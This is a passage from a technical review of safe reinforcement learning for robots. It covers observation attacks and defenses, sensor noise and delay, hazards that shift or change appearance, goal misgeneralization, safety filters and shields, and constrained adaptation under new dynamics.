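Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *TCRL* that earlier defenses treat the error at each step separately. They design a perturbation whose error can change only by a limited amount between steps, so that it builds up over time. Their defense trains an additional critic to estimate the highest cost that any permitted wrong reading could produce, and applies the budget to that estimate. It also discourages regular patterns in the reward, which an attacker could learn to exploit.

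They compared it with Liu and colleagues' training against the maximum-cost perturbation, using ten seeds:

| Task | Time-correlated: ordinary policy | Time-correlated: adversarial training | Time-correlated: TCRL | Maximum-cost: adversarial training | Maximum-cost: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
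| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Each defense had the lower cost against the perturbation it was built for. TCRL gave up less return than the adversarial policies in the original study, between 7% and 17%. The time-correlated perturbation is designed to lower reward as well as raise cost, yet TCRL's return on Car-Run rose by 18% under it. The perturbation may therefore also be far from the worst case for cost, which is a reason for caution about TCRL's low costs.

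Fan and colleagues retested defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released, one trained policy per task and defense. On Car-Circle, adversarial training reduced the cost under their perturbation only from 97 to about 65, and on Drone-Run the cost was higher than with no defense. A *smoothness penalty*, which trains the policy to act the same way on true and perturbed readings, protected best. One version reduced the cost to 0.8 on Car-Circle and to zero on Drone-Run, but its return on Drone-Run with correct readings was only 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended policy.

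Liu and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. In their tests, smoothness penalties left costs high or prevented the policy from learning the task. They attribute this to a conflict between the two objectives, because the penalty ties the policy's behavior in tempting, high-reward states to its behavior in ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues used a perturbation size of 0.10, two to four times the sizes in the original paper, which could explain some of the disagreement. Chance could also explain some of it, because there was only one policy per defense.

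A larger margin also helped. On Car-Run, policies trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly, earned 7% to 15% less reward, and incurred no cost at perturbation sizes up to 0.10. At 0.20, their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. These results are better support for the advice to stay away from hazards than the theoretical bound is.

### A small robot on an indoor track

Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The Lagrangian policy had trained on the robot itself, with a budget that allowed speeding on 5% of steps, and it sped on 4.2%. The policy received the robot's measured speed, its turning rate, and a camera image that another network had compressed into 128 numbers. The perturbations changed these 130 numbers inside the software, so they represent a compromised perception system rather than a change to the scene in front of the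 camera.

| Readings | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 of 20 |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 0 of 5 |
| Designed perturbation, size 0.1 | 17 of 19 |

The designed perturbation did not require access to the policy's network. A perturbation designed with that access, and twice as large, drove the robot off the track in all nine runs, while random noise of the same size again caused no exits. Five runs without an exit are weak evidence that noise is harmless, since a robot that left the track 40% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of completing all five. But the difference between the effects of random noise and designed perturbations is too large to be chance.

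Random noise of the same nominal size was more harmful in simulation than on the robot, raising average costs from below 1 to between 12 and 129 on four tasks. Perhaps the robot tolerated noise because it had learned from real, imperfect sensors, while the simulated policies had only received exact readings. The perturbed values are also quite different, so a noise size of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing in both settings.

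### Noise, bias and delay

Even without an attacker inside their software, most robots have sensors that are noisy, badly calibrated and late. The harm an error does depends on whether it lasts. For example, the earlier runner's speed has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s and exceeds its limit on 10% of steps. We assume the policy corrects its speed by exactly the error in the reading.

Suppose the sensor has a *bias* and always reads 0.05 m/s too low. This has the same effect as the faster floor, and the runner breaks its limit on 39% of steps. Random errors of the same typical size, drawn afresh at each step, matter much less because the robot's body can't follow every fluctuation. If it responds to the average of the last ten readings, the typical error shrinks to 0.016 m/s, and the runner breaks the limit on about 11% of steps, hardly more than with accurate readings.

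Designed perturbations are so harmful partly because they keep pushing the policy in a harmful direction. A miscalibrated sensor resembles them more than random noise does because its errors also keep pushing in one direction, although whether that direction is harmful depends on chance.

A *delay* produces an error that grows with speed. The car in the earlier example needs 6.25 m to stop from 10 m/s on a dry road. If its distance readings are 0.2 seconds old, the wall is 2 m closer than it appears. A policy that starts to brake when the reading is 6.25 m has only 4.25 m left, and hits the wall at 5.7 m/s. At 1 m/s, the same delay causes an error of 0.2 m. A fixed $\varepsilon$ describes this badly, because a limit large enough for the fast car is far too pessimistic for the slow one.

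Delays add up along the control loop. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) separates delays in observing the state, computing an action and carrying it out, and notes that only their total matters for decisions. A fast sensor therefore helps little if the motors respond slowly. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that outdated measurements can cause constraint violations even when nominal performance is acceptable. It recommends giving the policy a state that accounts for the delay and adding a safety filter at run time. The filter must also account for the delay, because if it used the old distance reading, the car would brake just as late.

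When a designer knows how the sensors err, planning for the errors can keep the policy within budget. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a grid world in which readings are noisy and different cells can look alike. A policy planned for those readings had a cost of 0.684, just under the limit of about 0.692, and a reward of 3.43. With full knowledge of its position, the best policy within the limit had a reward of 4.16, so uncertainty reduced the reward by about 18%. The policy planned for noisy readings tended to move toward the edge of the grid from some of the unsafe cells, while the fully informed policy used the central corridor.

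Few studies test how ordinary sensor faults affect whether a policy stays within its cost budget. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) varied observation delays from 0 to 20 steps, added noise, and made sensors freeze or drop out for up to 50 steps, but it varied the strictness of safety constraints in a separate experiment. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) offers more than sixty tasks, some with safety constraints, and lets researchers add random or adversarial disturbances to the observations. It reports that current algorithms often fall short on difficult tasks even when only one part of the system is disturbed.

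*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 robust algorithms across 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including delays. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both got much worse as the disturbances grew, and the type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would help. The library's two robust methods for constrained problems, RAMU and SPiDR, were both designed for changes in dynamics, so it has no constrained method designed for wrong observations.

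## What happens when hazards move or change appearance?

A policy can violate its constraints when a hazard moves or changes appearance, even if the sensors are accurate and the robot moves exactly as it did in training. Training favors any rule that keeps cost low in the training layouts. That rule may depend on features that happened to accompany the hazard there, such as its position or color, and it fails when the hazard no longer has those features.

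### Rules that training cannot tell apart

Suppose a cleaning robot trains in a simulated room with one wet patch that is always red and in the center, and each step on the patch adds 1 to the cost. The robot could stay within budget by avoiding wet floor, by avoiding red floor, or by keeping away from the center. All three rules produce the same paths in this room, so they have the same return and cost. The Lagrange multiplier depends only on the cost, so it can't steer training toward the intended rule of avoiding wet floor.

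A robot that keeps away from the center may drive through the patch if it is next to the door instead, and one that avoids red floor may drive through it if it is blue. The cost function would still count every wet step, but a frozen policy no longer learns from it.

If the state includes the hazard's position, moving the hazard changes the starting state but not the dynamics. The simulation lemma's term for starting states, which was 0.1 in the earlier example, rises to 100 for a layout that never occurred in training. No policy can incur a discounted cost above 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Randomizing mass or friction doesn't help, because it doesn't change the hazard's position.

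A change in obstacle size can have the same effect. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its cost limit around obstacles of the training radius and still have no guaranteed margin around larger ones. The usual cost counts only collisions, so passing an obstacle with 1 cm to spare gets the same cost as passing it with a meter to spare. A robot that learned to pass 0.5 m from the center of obstacles with a radius of 0.4 m will hit one with a radius of 0.6 m.

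### The lava world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of a moved hazard. A *gridworld* is a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In this test, the agent must cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal. It trains on a single layout and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower.

Each step earns a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 50, so a quick crossing has a positive return. After a million training steps, two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, had average returns of −72.5 and −78.5 on the shifted layouts. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others kept bumping into the same wall for the whole episode.

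These averages don't show how often the agents touched the lava. An agent that bumps into a wall for all 100 steps gets a return of −100 without touching the lava. The task also has no separate cost budget, so the experiment measures lost return rather than how far the agents exceed a budget.

The agents received the contents of every cell, so their input included the lava's new position. But with only one training layout, a policy can succeed by memorizing where to turn, without using the lava cells. Leike and colleagues suggest either a policy that uses the lava's observed position to steer around it, or one that stays as far as possible from where the lava was in training. The second doesn't need to observe the lava, but it protects only against small shifts.

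### Catastrophes on unseen maps

In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) varied the number of training layouts from 1 to 1,000. Each layout is a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal. Entering the lava ends the episode and counts as a catastrophe, while running out of time is an acceptable failure. The test layouts are new but come from the same random generator as the training ones.

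DQN, a standard algorithm, still entered the lava on some unseen maps after performing almost perfectly on 1,000 training maps. The plotted catastrophe rates reach about 9% of test maps. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on similar gridworlds in which 10,000 training maps were enough for perfect generalization, although that work did not measure safety.

The experiments tested two main remedies. The first was an *ensemble* of nine networks, trained separately from different random starting points. Averaging their estimates of each action's value makes it less likely that one network's mistake sends the agent into the lava. The second was a classifier, trained on recorded actions and their outcomes, that blocks any action to which it assigns more than a 50% probability of catastrophe. The agent then tries its next-best action, and the episode ends if the classifier blocks every action.

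Both remedies reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them. With more than 100 training maps, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than ordinary DQN agents, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe actions.

OATML (2019), the Oxford research group behind the work, also tested an ensemble of five agents in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels containing lava and monsters. The ensemble did not significantly reduce catastrophes. A jumping character can take about five steps to land in lava and cannot change course in mid-air. The group suspects that averaging can also make successive actions inconsistent, which matters more in a game with momentum. The delay is also a problem for the classifier, which blocks only actions that lead to disaster immediately.

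The ensemble was more useful as a warning. When the five agents had trained on only 10 levels, disagreement among them helped predict a catastrophe on the next step, so the system could have asked a person to intervene. Disagreement helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or after training on 200 levels.

### A coin that was always on the right

The clearest demonstration of agents learning a proxy involves a goal rather than a hazard. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still got past obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level because they had learned to move right.

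This difference probably arose because the generated training levels varied the arrangement of obstacles but not the position of the coin. The agent therefore had to respond to the obstacles themselves. If the lava had stayed in one place and the coin had moved, the agent might have learned to find the coin but relied on a stand-in for the lava, such as its usual location.

A policy that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. A robot may likewise avoid most moved hazards by luck, so researchers need to know how often a policy that can't detect the hazards would hit them.

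Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins throughout it. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the goal's position within a corner region of a maze, the agents kept using location as a stand-in for the goal until the region was quite large.

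Rare variations in training may help less under a cost budget. An agent that has learned the wrong goal always loses some reward when the coin moves, but layouts with a moved hazard, like the rarely sampled slippery floor, may add too little to the average cost to exceed the budget. Training would then put no pressure on the agent to stop relying on the stand-in.

In another maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, though training had given them no reason to prefer color to shape. A policy trained to avoid yellow lines might avoid yellow gems and run into red lines.

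The policy and its critic can learn different proxies for the intended goal. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had been. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the policy went through it in all 114 cases. By analogy, a cost critic used as a shield might fail on different layouts from the policy it supervises. It could catch some of the policy's mistakes, but an engineer couldn't assume that it had learned the true hazard.

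### A language-conditioned filter meets new objects

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested whether a safety filter can avoid objects it did not encounter in training. A *safety filter* is a shield that replaces an unsafe action with a safer one. In this study, an operator gives the filter an instruction such as "avoid the milk box", and it filters the actions of a simulated robot arm whose own controller does not act on the instruction.

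Let $h(s)$ be the arm's distance from the named object minus the smallest distance allowed, so a negative value is a violation. The filter's critic approximates

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{h(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state. This is the smallest margin the arm will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. When the estimated margin for a proposed action is too small, the filter substitutes another action. Its inputs are two camera views, the instruction and the arm's own position, which a pretrained vision-language model called π0.5 converts into a list of numbers. It has no cost budget, so the tests measure violations rather than overshoot.

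In two tasks, grabbing a block and wiping a table, the test scenes contained one object the arm had to avoid and one it could touch. The controller drove the arm toward each object in separate runs. The training objects were a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book, and the new ones were a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box.

| Task | Objects | Hit the object to avoid | Touched the permitted object |
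|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | Familiar | 26% | 74% |
| Grabbing | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping | Familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping | New | 56% | 70% |

Collisions rose in both tasks, but apparently for different reasons. In the grabbing task, the difference between the contact rates for the forbidden and permitted objects shrank from 48 percentage points to 8, so the filter almost stopped distinguishing between them. In the wiping task, the difference shrank only from 18 points to 14, and the filter mainly intervened less, whichever object the arm was approaching.

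A third task required the arm to stack colored blocks in a given order. The instruction names the block to grasp, so the rule is about reaching the right target rather than avoiding a hazard. Tabbara and colleagues report *order-correctness*, the share of episodes in which every block the arm grasps is the right one at that moment. An episode with no grasp counts as a failure.

| Blocks | Change from training | Order-correctness |
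|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 80% |
| Three | New colors | 82% |
| Three | New colors and shapes | 72% |
| Three | New colors and shapes, instruction names the wrong shape | 64% |
| Three | Two blocks of the same color, told apart only by shape | 62% |
| Four | None | 64% |
| Four | New colors | 44% |

If each rate comes from 50 episodes, as in the paper's main comparison, the fall from 82% to 72% is a difference of five episodes and could easily be chance. On the same assumption, collisions in the grabbing task doubled from 13 to 26, which is much harder to explain by chance.

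Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the filter uses both color and shape. The evidence for shape is weaker, because the filter was right 62% of the time, and choosing at random between two blocks would be right about half the time. They also note that π0.5's training data probably included similar objects, so the objects were new only to the filter. Repeating the tests with an image encoder trained from scratch would show how much the pretraining helps.

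### Failing to see a hazard and failing to avoid it

A robot may hit a hazard because its inputs or internal features don't reveal it, or because its policy responds badly even when they do. Better cameras can fix only the first problem. To tell the two apart, researchers can give the policy the hazard's true position and see how many violations remain.

Tabbara and colleagues ran such a comparison with familiar objects. One set of filters received exact object positions from the simulator, while another used the cameras. They also compared a single general filter with a separate filter for each object. These are the shares of episodes with a collision:

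| Filter | Grabbing | Wiping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 84% |
| General, exact positions | 46% | 48% |
| General, cameras | 46% | 72% |
| Separate, exact positions | 48% | 18% |
| Separate, cameras | 56% | 58% |

In the grabbing task, the general filter did no better with exact positions than with cameras, so poor vision explains little of its collision rate. Vision mattered much more in the wiping task, where exact positions lowered the collision rate by 24 points for the general filter and 40 for the separate ones. The arm still hit objects even when the filter had their exact positions.

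The gridworld results also suggest that agents failed to avoid hazards they could see. Kenton and colleagues tested agents that saw the whole map and agents that saw only the three-by-three area around them. Seeing the whole map helped agents reach the goal, but catastrophe rates were similar. The three-by-three area includes every cell the agent can enter next, so the lava was probably visible before each fatal step.

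Information can also be lost between the camera and the decision, because many recent filters work on a *latent*, a compressed description of the image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if a safe state and an unsafe one share the same latent, the filter must treat them identically, so it either accepts a dangerous action or refuses a harmless one. Of the three designs the paper compares, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

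### Object labels, uncertainty and pretrained vision

Giving a policy object labels instead of raw pixels removes some misleading detail. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) introduces six camera-based tasks with cost budgets in the video game Doom, such as collecting items without standing on lava. In one task, replacing the image with a version that gives each type of object a fixed color increased a constrained policy's reward by 21% at a similar cost. This would be expected if training holds the cost near the budget, since a policy that recognizes objects better can then collect more reward without breaking the constraint.

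Fixed colors would also protect a policy against new textures, provided the labels remained correct. In HASARD the game supplies the labels, whereas a robot would need a vision system that recognizes the changed hazard. Adding depth information raised reward by 34% in another task, but the algorithm ignores cost, so this is only weak evidence about safety. The main experiments test each policy on the difficulty level it trained on. Higher levels change the layout and add new hazards, so running a policy on the next level without retraining would be a useful test of transfer.

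Uncertainty estimates can help when a scene looks unfamiliar. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that safety filters built on a learned world model can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar scenes as safe. Their filter treats high model uncertainty as a possible hazard and steers away from it. In simulation and on a real robot arm, it detected potentially unsafe situations in advance.

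But uncertainty is a poor warning if every model has learned the same proxy. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misdirected behavior across training runs with different random seeds. An ensemble of those agents would mostly agree on moving right, which would look like confidence. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing the model's predictions with what the robot observes, and making the filter more cautious as the errors grow. This could expose a mistake that all the models share, but only if it causes prediction errors before the robot reaches the hazard.

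General-purpose vision models do not yet detect danger reliably. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of them on 500 images of robot arms, half of which showed a violation of a stated rule. The most accurate model overall recognized 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the violations. Another caught 85.6% of the violations but wrongly flagged 64.4% of the safe images. Four of the eleven detected fewer than 2% of the violations, so a filter that relied on one of them would almost never intervene.

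## Can a policy adapt to new dynamics without violating constraints?

An adaptive policy uses what happens in the new environment to correct its behavior, so it doesn't have to be cautious enough for every environment it might face. But it has to act to learn how the new environment differs from training, and the most informative actions may incur the cost it is meant to avoid.

A policy can sometimes learn new dynamics safely. The car in the earlier example can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a slippery one. Braking gently at 2 m/s² works equally well on both, so the car learns nothing from it, but it can tell the roads apart at once by braking hard. If the road is slippery and the car first brakes hard at 10 m/s, only 10 m from a wall, it hits the wall, because it needs 12.5 m to stop. If it does the same test 30 m from the wall, it learns the same thing and stops in time. No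 safe test exists for a hazard that a robot can detect only by touching it.

The harm also depends on how much experience the policy needs in the new environment, which ranges from about a hundred steps to a million across the methods below.

### Inferring hidden parameters from recent steps

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, study robots whose mass, friction, damping and other properties change from one episode to the next. The robot cannot observe these properties, so a *function encoder* infers their effect. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of $k$ neural networks:

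$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The networks $g_i$ learn from 1,000 simulated episodes and then stay fixed. On a new robot, a least-squares fit finds the coefficients $b_i$ that best reproduce the transitions observed so far. In a simple case, one network might predict the effect of the throttle and another the drag of the floor. The fit would then give the drag network a smaller coefficient on ice. The fit is quick enough to repeat as new transitions arrive.

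The policy receives the coefficients as part of its input, so it can act differently on ice without any change to its weights. The shield uses the predictions to check actions near hazards:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, execute the policy's action without further checks.
2. Otherwise, draw several candidate actions from the policy and predict the next state for each.
3. Subtract a safety margin from each predicted clearance, meaning the distance to the nearest hazard beyond the required minimum.
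4. Choose at random among the highest-scoring candidates with a positive score. If there are none, take the candidate with the highest score.

The margin comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to bound the next one. With 100 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate $\delta$ of 2%, the bound $\Gamma$ is the second-largest error. The shield uses an adaptive version, which adjusts $\Gamma$ as new errors come in. It subtracts $\Gamma$ twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the hazard can both be wrong. If $\Gamma$ is 3 cm, an action with a predicted clearance of 12 cm scores 6 cm and passes, while one with 5 cm scores −1 cm and fails.

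Kwon and colleagues also change the training objective to discourage actions with a high expected future cost, so the policy depends less on the shield.

### The guarantee does not cover the adaptation period

A step can be unsafe only if no action passes the check or if the prediction error exceeds $\Gamma$. Kwon and colleagues therefore bound the long-run share of unsafe steps by

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

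where $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps on which no action passes. If that happens on 5% of steps, the bound is 6.9%. The theorem does not limit $\bar\epsilon$ itself, and if no action ever passes, the bound is 100%.

A short prediction horizon can make $\bar\epsilon$ large. The shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead because errors compound over longer predictions. At 10 m/s and ten decisions per second, the car travels 2 m in two steps but needs 6.25 m to stop even on a dry road, so by the time such a shield predicts a collision, no action can prevent it.

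The proof also assumes that the state reveals where the hazards are and that prediction errors stay within $\Gamma$ at least 98% of the time. Conformal prediction needs a record of past errors, so the shield has no conformal margin for the first 100 steps of each episode, when the function encoder has the least data about the new robot. The theorem still holds because it averages cost over an infinitely long run, and the first 100 steps don't affect that average. For the same reason, it doesn't guarantee anything about violations while the policy is adapting.

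Even in the best case, where some action always passes, a 2% failure rate allows 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. Without a shield, RCPO, an ordinary constrained algorithm, was already below 2% in five of the eight tasks by the end of training.

### Tests outside the training range

In training, Kwon and colleagues multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The test factors were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, except that one task used a narrower range for damping. Three of the four tasks also gained two hazards. A simple point robot and a car each attempted all four tasks, which included reaching a goal and pushing an object, with three seeds and 100 test episodes per policy.

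The full method stayed close to the best combination of high return and low cost in every task, even though the competing algorithms received the true parameter values as input. CPO and Saute also kept costs low but earned less reward, so the shield's main advantage was that it gave up less return to keep costs low. The shield was active on 7% to 29% of steps and made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to compute.

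The benefit was less consistent for costs at the end of training. Kwon and colleagues tried four numbers of candidate actions on each of the eight combinations of robot and task. The full method had a lower cost than plain RCPO in 19 of the 32 cases and than PPO-Lag in 24. The largest improvement was for the point robot following a circle, where the share of unsafe steps fell from 13.4% with PPO-Lag to between 2.0% and 4.3%. The budget was zero, so all of these policies still exceeded it.

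Knowing the parameters, such as how slippery the floor is, is not enough to keep a policy safe, because it must also have learned how to act under them. In a separate comparison, six algorithms trained either with fixed parameters or with parameters that changed every episode and were included in the policy's input. For the point robot, the combined cost during training rose from 18.0 with fixed parameters to 38.4 with changing ones, while the return fell from 25.9 to 16.5.

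### A shield for insulin doses

The diabetes study, in which most policies did worse on unseen patients, used a related shield. Its model combines several learned patterns of glucose change, weighted by the patient's recent history. It predicts glucose over the next two hours with an average error of 2.8 mg/dL.

What the shield does depends on the current reading:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Action of the shield |
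|---|---|
| Below 60 | Gives carbohydrates and blocks insulin |
| 60 to 80 | Leaves the decision to the policy |
| 80 or above | Makes actions less likely if predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises too high |

The shield pauses between 60 and 80 because small prediction errors there could trigger repeated, unnecessary corrections. A patient in this range may already be below the clinical limit of 70.

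Kwon and colleagues prove that if the probability of the model overestimating glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the prediction period is at most $\alpha$, any action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The average error is well below 10 mg/dL, but the theorem depends on the largest overestimate in the period.

The practical shield also makes an action that fails the check less likely without ruling it out, so a poor policy can remain dangerous with the shield on. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 0.9 and a safe one 0.1. Subtracting a penalty of 3 from the logarithm of the dangerous dose's probability reduces that probability to 0.31 after renormalization.

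These are the changes on unseen patients when the shield was on. The last column is the change in the *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation of glucose as a percentage of its mean), so a positive number means glucose became less stable.

| Algorithm | Time in range, type 1 (points) | Time in range, type 2 with pump (points) | Time in range, type 2 without pump (points) | Variation, type 2 without pump (points) |
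|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

The paper highlights gains of 13 to 14 points, but these come only from type 2 patients with a pump. Without a pump, three algorithms kept patients in range slightly longer but made their glucose less stable, which can itself be harmful. CRPO did best in that setting, but its reported standard deviation across seeds is exactly zero, so the result may come from a single training run.

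PCPO, which had never learned the task, gained little from the predictive shield and still kept patients in range less than half the time. For such weak policies, a simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes did better because it could override them. With most other policies, the fixed rules did worse than the predictive shield and often worse than no shield. They corrected high glucose with too much insulin, then low glucose with food, which caused large swings.

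With the shield, CPO, PPO-Lag, RCPO and CRPO averaged about the same time in range across the three settings as they had without it on the patient they trained on. TRPO-Lag, FOCOPS and CUP remained about 4, 8 and 10 points short. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the model's predictions because they rely on recent history.

### Learning from memory instead of changing weights

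A shield needs some way to predict danger. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a robot moves around a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles. The robot observes only its own position, so it can discover an obstacle only by hitting it. Each step onto an obstacle adds 1 to the cost.

The SCARED method trains a *transformer*, a neural network that processes long sequences, on many such grids. The network receives the full history of states, actions, rewards and costs, including earlier episodes on the same grid. Its weights stay fixed during testing, but its behavior can change as the history grows. After hitting an obstacle in the first episode, the robot can go around it in the second.

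Unlike the frozen policies described earlier, the policy also receives its remaining budget as an input, so it can act more conservatively as its costs add up.

The constraint applies to every episode, including the first. Let $C_k$ be the expected cost of episode $k$ and $J_k$ its expected return. For a budget $d$, SCARED maximizes

$$\sum_k J_k-\lambda\sum_k\max(0,\;C_k-d),$$

and uses the most expensive episode to update $\lambda$. Suppose the budget is 5 and two episodes cost 9 and 1. Their average is on budget, but the first still incurs a penalty of $4\lambda$, so a safe later episode cannot compensate for a dangerous early one.

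Moeini and colleagues prove that, assuming strong duality, any policy these updates converge to is the best one within the budget. They do not prove that the updates converge, and the theorem does not guarantee safety on test grids that differ from the training grids.

They tested such a difference directly by placing obstacles and goals mostly near the center in training and mostly near the edges in testing. Under the formula in the main text, a training obstacle was about 17 times less likely to appear in a given corner than in the center, so corner obstacles were rare but not absent. The proof in the appendix instead uses squared distance, which would make corner obstacles almost nonexistent in training. How severe the test was depends on which formula the experiments used.

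Over successive episodes, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell, both on the grid and in continuous versions with simulated robots. Nearly all episodes stayed within budget, and a larger budget led to a higher return. The grid tests used budgets of 1 to 10, which allowed a few collisions while the robot learned the map, so a robot that must never hit anything could not learn it this way.

### Adapting the weights in a few steps

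*Meta-learning* trains a policy on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one with few updates. MAML, a standard method, searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps produce a good policy. A safe version of MAML adds a penalty for cost. SafeMeta, which Xu and Zhu introduced in 2025, calculates a safe update directly and is designed to keep the policy safe at every stage of adaptation.

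Neither MAML with a penalty nor SafeMeta worked well in tests by Moeini and colleagues. MAML did not become both safe and effective in any environment. SafeMeta increased its return on tasks with a new target speed but did not reduce its violations. Changing the budget had little effect on either method.

The tests with invisible obstacles favor SCARED because the meta-learning methods retain information from earlier episodes only in their weights. The speed tasks are a fairer comparison because they don't require the robot to remember a map.

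Recorded data could also replace some of the trial and error. Moeini and colleagues describe an earlier method from Luo and others that trains a safety critic across several environments, then adapts it to a new one using a small amount of recorded data. The critic then works with a recovery policy to limit violations while the main policy learns.

### Staying within budget under every sampled model

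SBSRL, the method of Vignola and colleagues, is designed to stay within budget from the first episode. It starts with a probability distribution over possible dynamics, draws $M$ complete models $f^1,\ldots,f^M$ from it, and looks for a policy that satisfies

$$C_{f^m}(\pi)\le d-\text{margin}\qquad\text{for every } m=1,\ldots,M.$$

Domain randomization would constrain only the average cost across the sampled models. In SBSRL, each sampled model also keeps the same properties throughout a run, which rules out the impossible combinations of winds that made the robust planner reject a safe drone flight. New data from each episode narrow the distribution of models, so the policy has fewer unlikely dangers to guard against and can earn more reward.

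A cautious policy may never visit the states that would narrow the distribution over models. SBSRL therefore adds a second constraint, which requires each policy to collect enough information. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, the robot has to explore, but only in ways that stay within the cost budget under every sampled model.

For the safety guarantee, at least one sample must be close to the real dynamics. Vignola and colleagues show that this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

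$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ bounds the error of the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $B=\phi=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, four state variables require about 1,200 samples. The simulated runner HalfCheetah has 17, which would require about 360 billion.

Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and find that far fewer samples are enough in practice. For larger problems, they replace the probabilistic model with an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof does not cover. They report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on robotic hardware. The hardware tests support the practical method but cannot confirm the guarantee's assumptions, such as a correct value of $B$.

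The value of $B$ must come from prior knowledge, such as knowledge of the gap between a simulator and the robot. The designer also needs an initial policy that is safe, with some margin, under all the dynamics the initial model allows. If $B$ is too small, the samples may all miss the real dynamics, and if it is too large, there may be no such policy.

### Forgetting a constraint

Dynamics may also change repeatedly over a robot's lifetime. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) requires a policy to stay within budget on its current task and every earlier task, while losing little of its return on earlier tasks. *Catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old skills while learning new ones, can therefore violate a constraint as well as reduce performance.

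In one benchmark, HalfCheetah must run without exceeding 3.21 m/s, and every million steps it loses a leg or gets one back. In another, a robot arm performs a sequence of tasks without tipping over a coffee mug.

The running task suggests how a policy could unlearn its speed limit. If the damaged robot cannot reach the limit of 3.21 m/s, its cost is zero, the Lagrange multiplier falls to zero, and training rewards only speed for a million steps. When the leg is restored, the robot may run far over the limit.

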